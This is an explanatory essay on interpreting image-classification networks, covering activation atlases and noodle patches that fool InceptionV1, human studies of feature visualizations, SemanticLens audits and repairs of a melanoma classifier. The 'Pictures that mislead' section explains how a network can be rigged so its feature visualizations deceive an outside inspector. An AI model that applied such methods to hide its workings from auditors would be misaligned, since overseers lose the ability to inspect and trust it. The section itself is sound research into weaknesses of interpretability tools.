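Predicting how an edit to a photograph will change the network's output is a demanding test for any summary, and a map of InceptionV1's activations passed a version of it in 2019. The map suggested that noodles count towards the class "wok". OpenAI reported that adding noodles to the corner of photographs of frying pans fooled the network 45% of the time.

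### Noodles and woks

The map is called an activation atlas. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, build one as follows.

1. Sample: run a million ImageNet training images through the network and record the activations of all the units in one layer, at one random position in each image. A layer of 512 units gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
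2. Arrange: place similar lists near each other on a flat map, using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.
3. Average: lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Draw: synthesise a small image, or icon, that produces activations like each cell's average.
5. Label: multiply activations by gradients to estimate how much each cell raises or lowers each class score.

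In the fourth step, the image has to reproduce a combination of activations, so making a few units very active isn't enough. If v is the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the synthesised image produces, Carter and colleagues maximise

(h · v) × (cosine similarity of h and v)ⁿ

Suppose v is (3, 4). An image that gives h = (10, 0) has a dot product of 30 with v, and one that gives h = (3, 4) has a dot product of 25. But their cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1, so with n = 1 the second image scores higher, at 25 compared with 18.

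Each icon therefore shows a combination of units that actually occurs, so there is no need to choose between units and directions in advance. In a middle layer, for example, cells that look like windows, cranes and water support "fireboat". The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water cells help tell the two classes apart.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues sort the icons by how much more each icon supports one class than the other. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", an icon resembling noodles appeared on the wok side. They suspected that the training images contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

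The atlas alone couldn't establish that the network treats noodles as evidence of a wok, because an icon that looks like noodles to a person might represent something else, and a gradient only estimates an effect. Pasting real noodles into a photograph tests both whether the icon represents noodles and whether they change the prediction, and the test could have failed. It also revealed a fault that measuring accuracy on similar photographs would miss, because noodles are a useful clue as long as they mostly appear in woks. OpenAI compares this to problems of fairness and bias, where a network may also rely on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it.

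Carter and colleagues found other patches in the same way. An icon on the "great white shark" side resembled a baseball, apparently because red stitching looks like a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class and compared each patch with random noise, to check that the patch wasn't working just by covering up the original object. The patches produced the intended class in about two images out of five. This rose to about half with the best corner and size, but the researchers chose these after seeing the results, so the higher figure reflects the best of several attempts.

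OpenAI reports that some of the patches worked up to 93% of the time. Carter and colleagues add that some icons had no effect as patches, and that not every pair of classes yields a patch. To know how often a guess based on an atlas is right, we would have to count the failures too. It would also help to have a second group guess from the training photographs alone, since someone who looked through hundreds of photographs of woks might well notice the noodles.

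An atlas is less useful for improving a network. Its layout depends on UMAP's settings, and a badly chosen grid can hide important features by averaging them with others. Similar features also appear in different places on different maps. Carter and colleagues therefore consider atlases inadequate for comparing successive versions of a model, which a developer would need to do to see whether a fix worked.

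### Can people predict a unit's activation?

The experts who made the atlas also chose the patches. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested other people under controlled conditions, using single filters of InceptionV1 instead of combinations. Participants saw nine images that activated a filter strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

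The first experiment had ten participants. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images as references and 92% of the time with real photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and filters that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

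The scores are high, but the task is easy. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the filter's range, and people can often match photographs without knowing which feature matters. If all the references show dogs on grass and only one new photograph does, that one is the right choice whether the filter responds to noses, fur or grass.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task depend on the feature itself. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the paper's own authors, who served as experts.

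Crowdworkers were right about 67% of the time with synthesised images and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included photographs and a mix of both. Without any reference images, they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. The experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, a person who knows it in a proportion k of trials is right in k + (1 − k)/2 of them. We can then work out k from the accuracy:

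| Task | References | Accuracy | Proportion known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photograph | Real photographs | 92% | 84% |
| Strong or weak photograph | Synthesised images | 82% | 64% |
| Effect of covering a part | Synthesised images | 67% | 34% |
| Effect of covering a part | None | 60% | 20% |

So the synthesised images gave people the answer in about one more trial in seven than the covered photographs alone did. The benefit is real but small. Some of the difficulty comes from the task, because a fixed-size square often covers several features at once. Accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects.

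Larger networks might be easier to understand, since they have more units to divide the features among. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They again used the easier task, in which people choose between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

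Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had real photographs as references. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training images, and slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. Synthesised images were less useful than photographs for every network on which the study tested them.

For two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, the study then used slightly less extreme new photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret in this one.

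This is a serious problem for labels based only on a unit's strongest responses, such as Network Dissection's, and a good reason to test Cammarata's themes on ordinary photographs too.

In all three studies, participants saw example images for one unit at a time. No study used a correlation table or an importance ranking, so the results show how well people understand the parts of a network, but are only indirect evidence of whether people could predict its decisions.

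### Pictures that mislead

Synthesised images can also completely misrepresent a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that the images synthesised for its units were misleading, but the network still classified photographs almost exactly as before.

Their first method uses a small circuit. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. An added unit E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, which is easy to learn because the two look so different. Two further units then block one of the signals, and unit A adds up what is left. With 100 as the blocking strength, the circuit works like this:

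| Image | F | D | E | B = max(D − 100E, 0) | C = max(F − 100(1 − E), 0) | A = B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesised feathers | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesised doughnut | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Synthesising an image to activate unit A produces a doughnut, although in photographs A responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues installed this circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the synthesised images show the Mona Lisa.

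The second method adds components that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only when activations are unusually high, as they are for synthesised images. It therefore needs no detector for synthesised images. In a ResNet-50, it made the synthesised images for all 512 units of one layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such methods to hide what its model does from an outside inspector.

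Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class and tested whether it activated the same units in earlier layers as photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored around 0, so a synthesised cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

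This check covers only pictures for the last layer, which must pass through the whole network. Pictures for units in earlier layers might do better. The check would also be a good test of Cammarata's newer procedure, which tries to keep activations close to those that photographs produce.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no picture of this kind can guarantee an understanding of a unit in an arbitrary network, because we can infer little about a unit's response to other images from the one that activates it most. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 10 for the same synthesised image. One has an activation of 9 for a photograph of a cat and 0 for a photograph of a dog, and the other has the reverse. The picture is the same for both units, so we can't use it to tell which one responds to cats.

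The proof is about what the pictures can guarantee, and they can still help in practice. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better with them than without them. But a label based only on a synthesised image is a guess about how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always looking at real images as well. However, someone with access to the network can manipulate those too.

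The feather circuit shows why it helps to combine methods. Network Dissection uses photographs, so it would label unit A correctly. Removing A would help confirm this label, because it would damage the network's recognition of feathers but not of doughnuts. The noodle test is reliable for a similar reason. Although the atlas's icons are synthesised images, the noodles that fooled the network were real.

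### Searching for suspicious units

Browsing pictures for thousands of units is slow, and a person may not know what to look for. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) make the units searchable by text. Fraunhofer HHI, where much of the team works, lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

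For each unit, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part with CRP, the method that traces relevance back through a network. A second network, trained to match images with text, turns each crop into a list of numbers, and SemanticLens averages these into one list per unit. It does the same with a phrase such as "palm tree". The match between a phrase and a unit is

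match = similarity(phrase, unit) − similarity(empty text, unit)

where the similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree", 0.20 to "curved horns" and 0.22 to empty text. The matches are 0.08 and −0.02, so the unit gets the label "palm tree". CRP then estimates how relevant the unit is to each prediction.

Dreyer and colleagues used this to audit a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the class "ox", they listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees, carts and Indian people, all common in photographs of oxen at work. Several relevant units matched these spurious concepts. Some units matched nothing on the list and are worth inspecting by hand, because they may encode faults that nobody thought to list.

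They then tested whether these features alone could produce an "ox" prediction, using generated pictures without an ox. They measured how often a real photograph of an ox got a higher ox score than a generated picture. When the generated picture contained only one of the features (a palm tree, a cart or a person), the real photograph scored higher more than 98% of the time, so no single feature had much effect. When it contained all three, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Testing only one feature at a time would have made the problem look much smaller.

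In each of the 26 other classes it covered, the audit found relevant units for spurious or background concepts, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. The network may not make serious mistakes on all of these classes, though. Dreyer and colleagues take each unit's highest relevance on any test image, so a unit that matters for one unusual photograph can stand out. The palm tree result also shows that a relevant unit can have little effect by itself. Each suspicious unit needs its own test with edited or generated images.

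The labels depend on how well the second network's measure of similarity matches people's judgements. In a user study with more than 218 crowdworkers, Dreyer and colleagues compared people's judgements of example images with computed scores, including clarity, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit most. The correlations were above 0.74.

By these scores, a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard one. The 2023 study measured something different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict its finding that newer and larger networks are no easier to interpret. Clarity measures how easy a unit is to name, and a clear unit isn't necessarily easy to predict. For example, a unit has high clarity if the images that activate it most strongly all show the same breed of dog, even if nobody can predict its response to other images.

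### Repairing a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also tried to correct a medical network, a VGG16 that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They labelled the VGG16's units using a second network trained on skin images. Some units matched signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil. Others matched things that should not affect a diagnosis. Units for reddish skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while units for rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

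They tried two repairs. The first removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer without retraining. The second removed training images that contained the unwanted features, then retrained the network. They found these images by looking at the ones that activated the labelled units most. During retraining, they also pasted plasters, rulers and similar features onto random images, so that these features no longer indicated either answer.

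Removing the units worked in both repairs, as measured by accuracy on test images without the unwanted features. The gain was largest for melanoma, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

But when Dreyer and colleagues added the unwanted features to test images, they found that removing 40 units had made the network only slightly less sensitive to them. A reddish tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Retraining was the only repair that greatly reduced this sensitivity.

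One likely reason is that the remaining units also responded to the unwanted features, but too weakly to be labelled with them. Suppose a plaster changes the score by 2 through a unit labelled "plaster" and by 0.01 through each of 400 others. Removing the labelled unit reduces the total effect from 6 to 4, so two thirds of the shortcut remains. This redundancy makes a shortcut hard to remove even when the label is right, and it also makes the importance of single filters hard to measure.

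The effect of the red tint is also surprising. The labels suggest that reddish skin counts towards "not melanoma", so a red tint should make the network more accurate on images without melanoma, but it made the network less accurate. An artificial tint may differ from naturally red skin, for example because it also changes the colour of the mole, or the network may use redness in ways that the labelled units don't capture.

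Removing filters has worked better when researchers chose them by their measured effect on the fault they wanted to correct. Ghorbani and Zou made their gender classifier much more accurate for black women this way, which was possible because they had images that showed the fault. A hospital could do the same by pasting rulers and plasters onto its own scans and removing the units that cause the most changes in diagnosis. Yang and colleagues' proposal to eliminate filters from a brain-scan network would need a similar test, because accuracy on ordinary scans can rise even if the network still relies on a shortcut.

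Removing a unit can also harm predictions that have nothing to do with the fault. In the ImageNet network, the palm tree unit was highly relevant to thatched roofs as well as oxen, and the watermark unit to several unrelated classes. In the last layer, a developer can avoid this by setting only the unit's weight to "ox" to zero, which leaves every other class score unchanged, but this isn't possible for units in earlier layers.

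Labelling the melanoma network's units was most useful as a guide to the training data. Dreyer and colleagues used the labels to find images with plasters and rulers, then retrained the network to correct it. However, earlier studies had reported most of these features in skin images, and the team took its list of spurious concepts from those studies. A developer who had read them could have pasted the same features onto the training images without labelling any units. SemanticLens would have a clearer advantage on a dataset whose shortcuts nobody has described yet.
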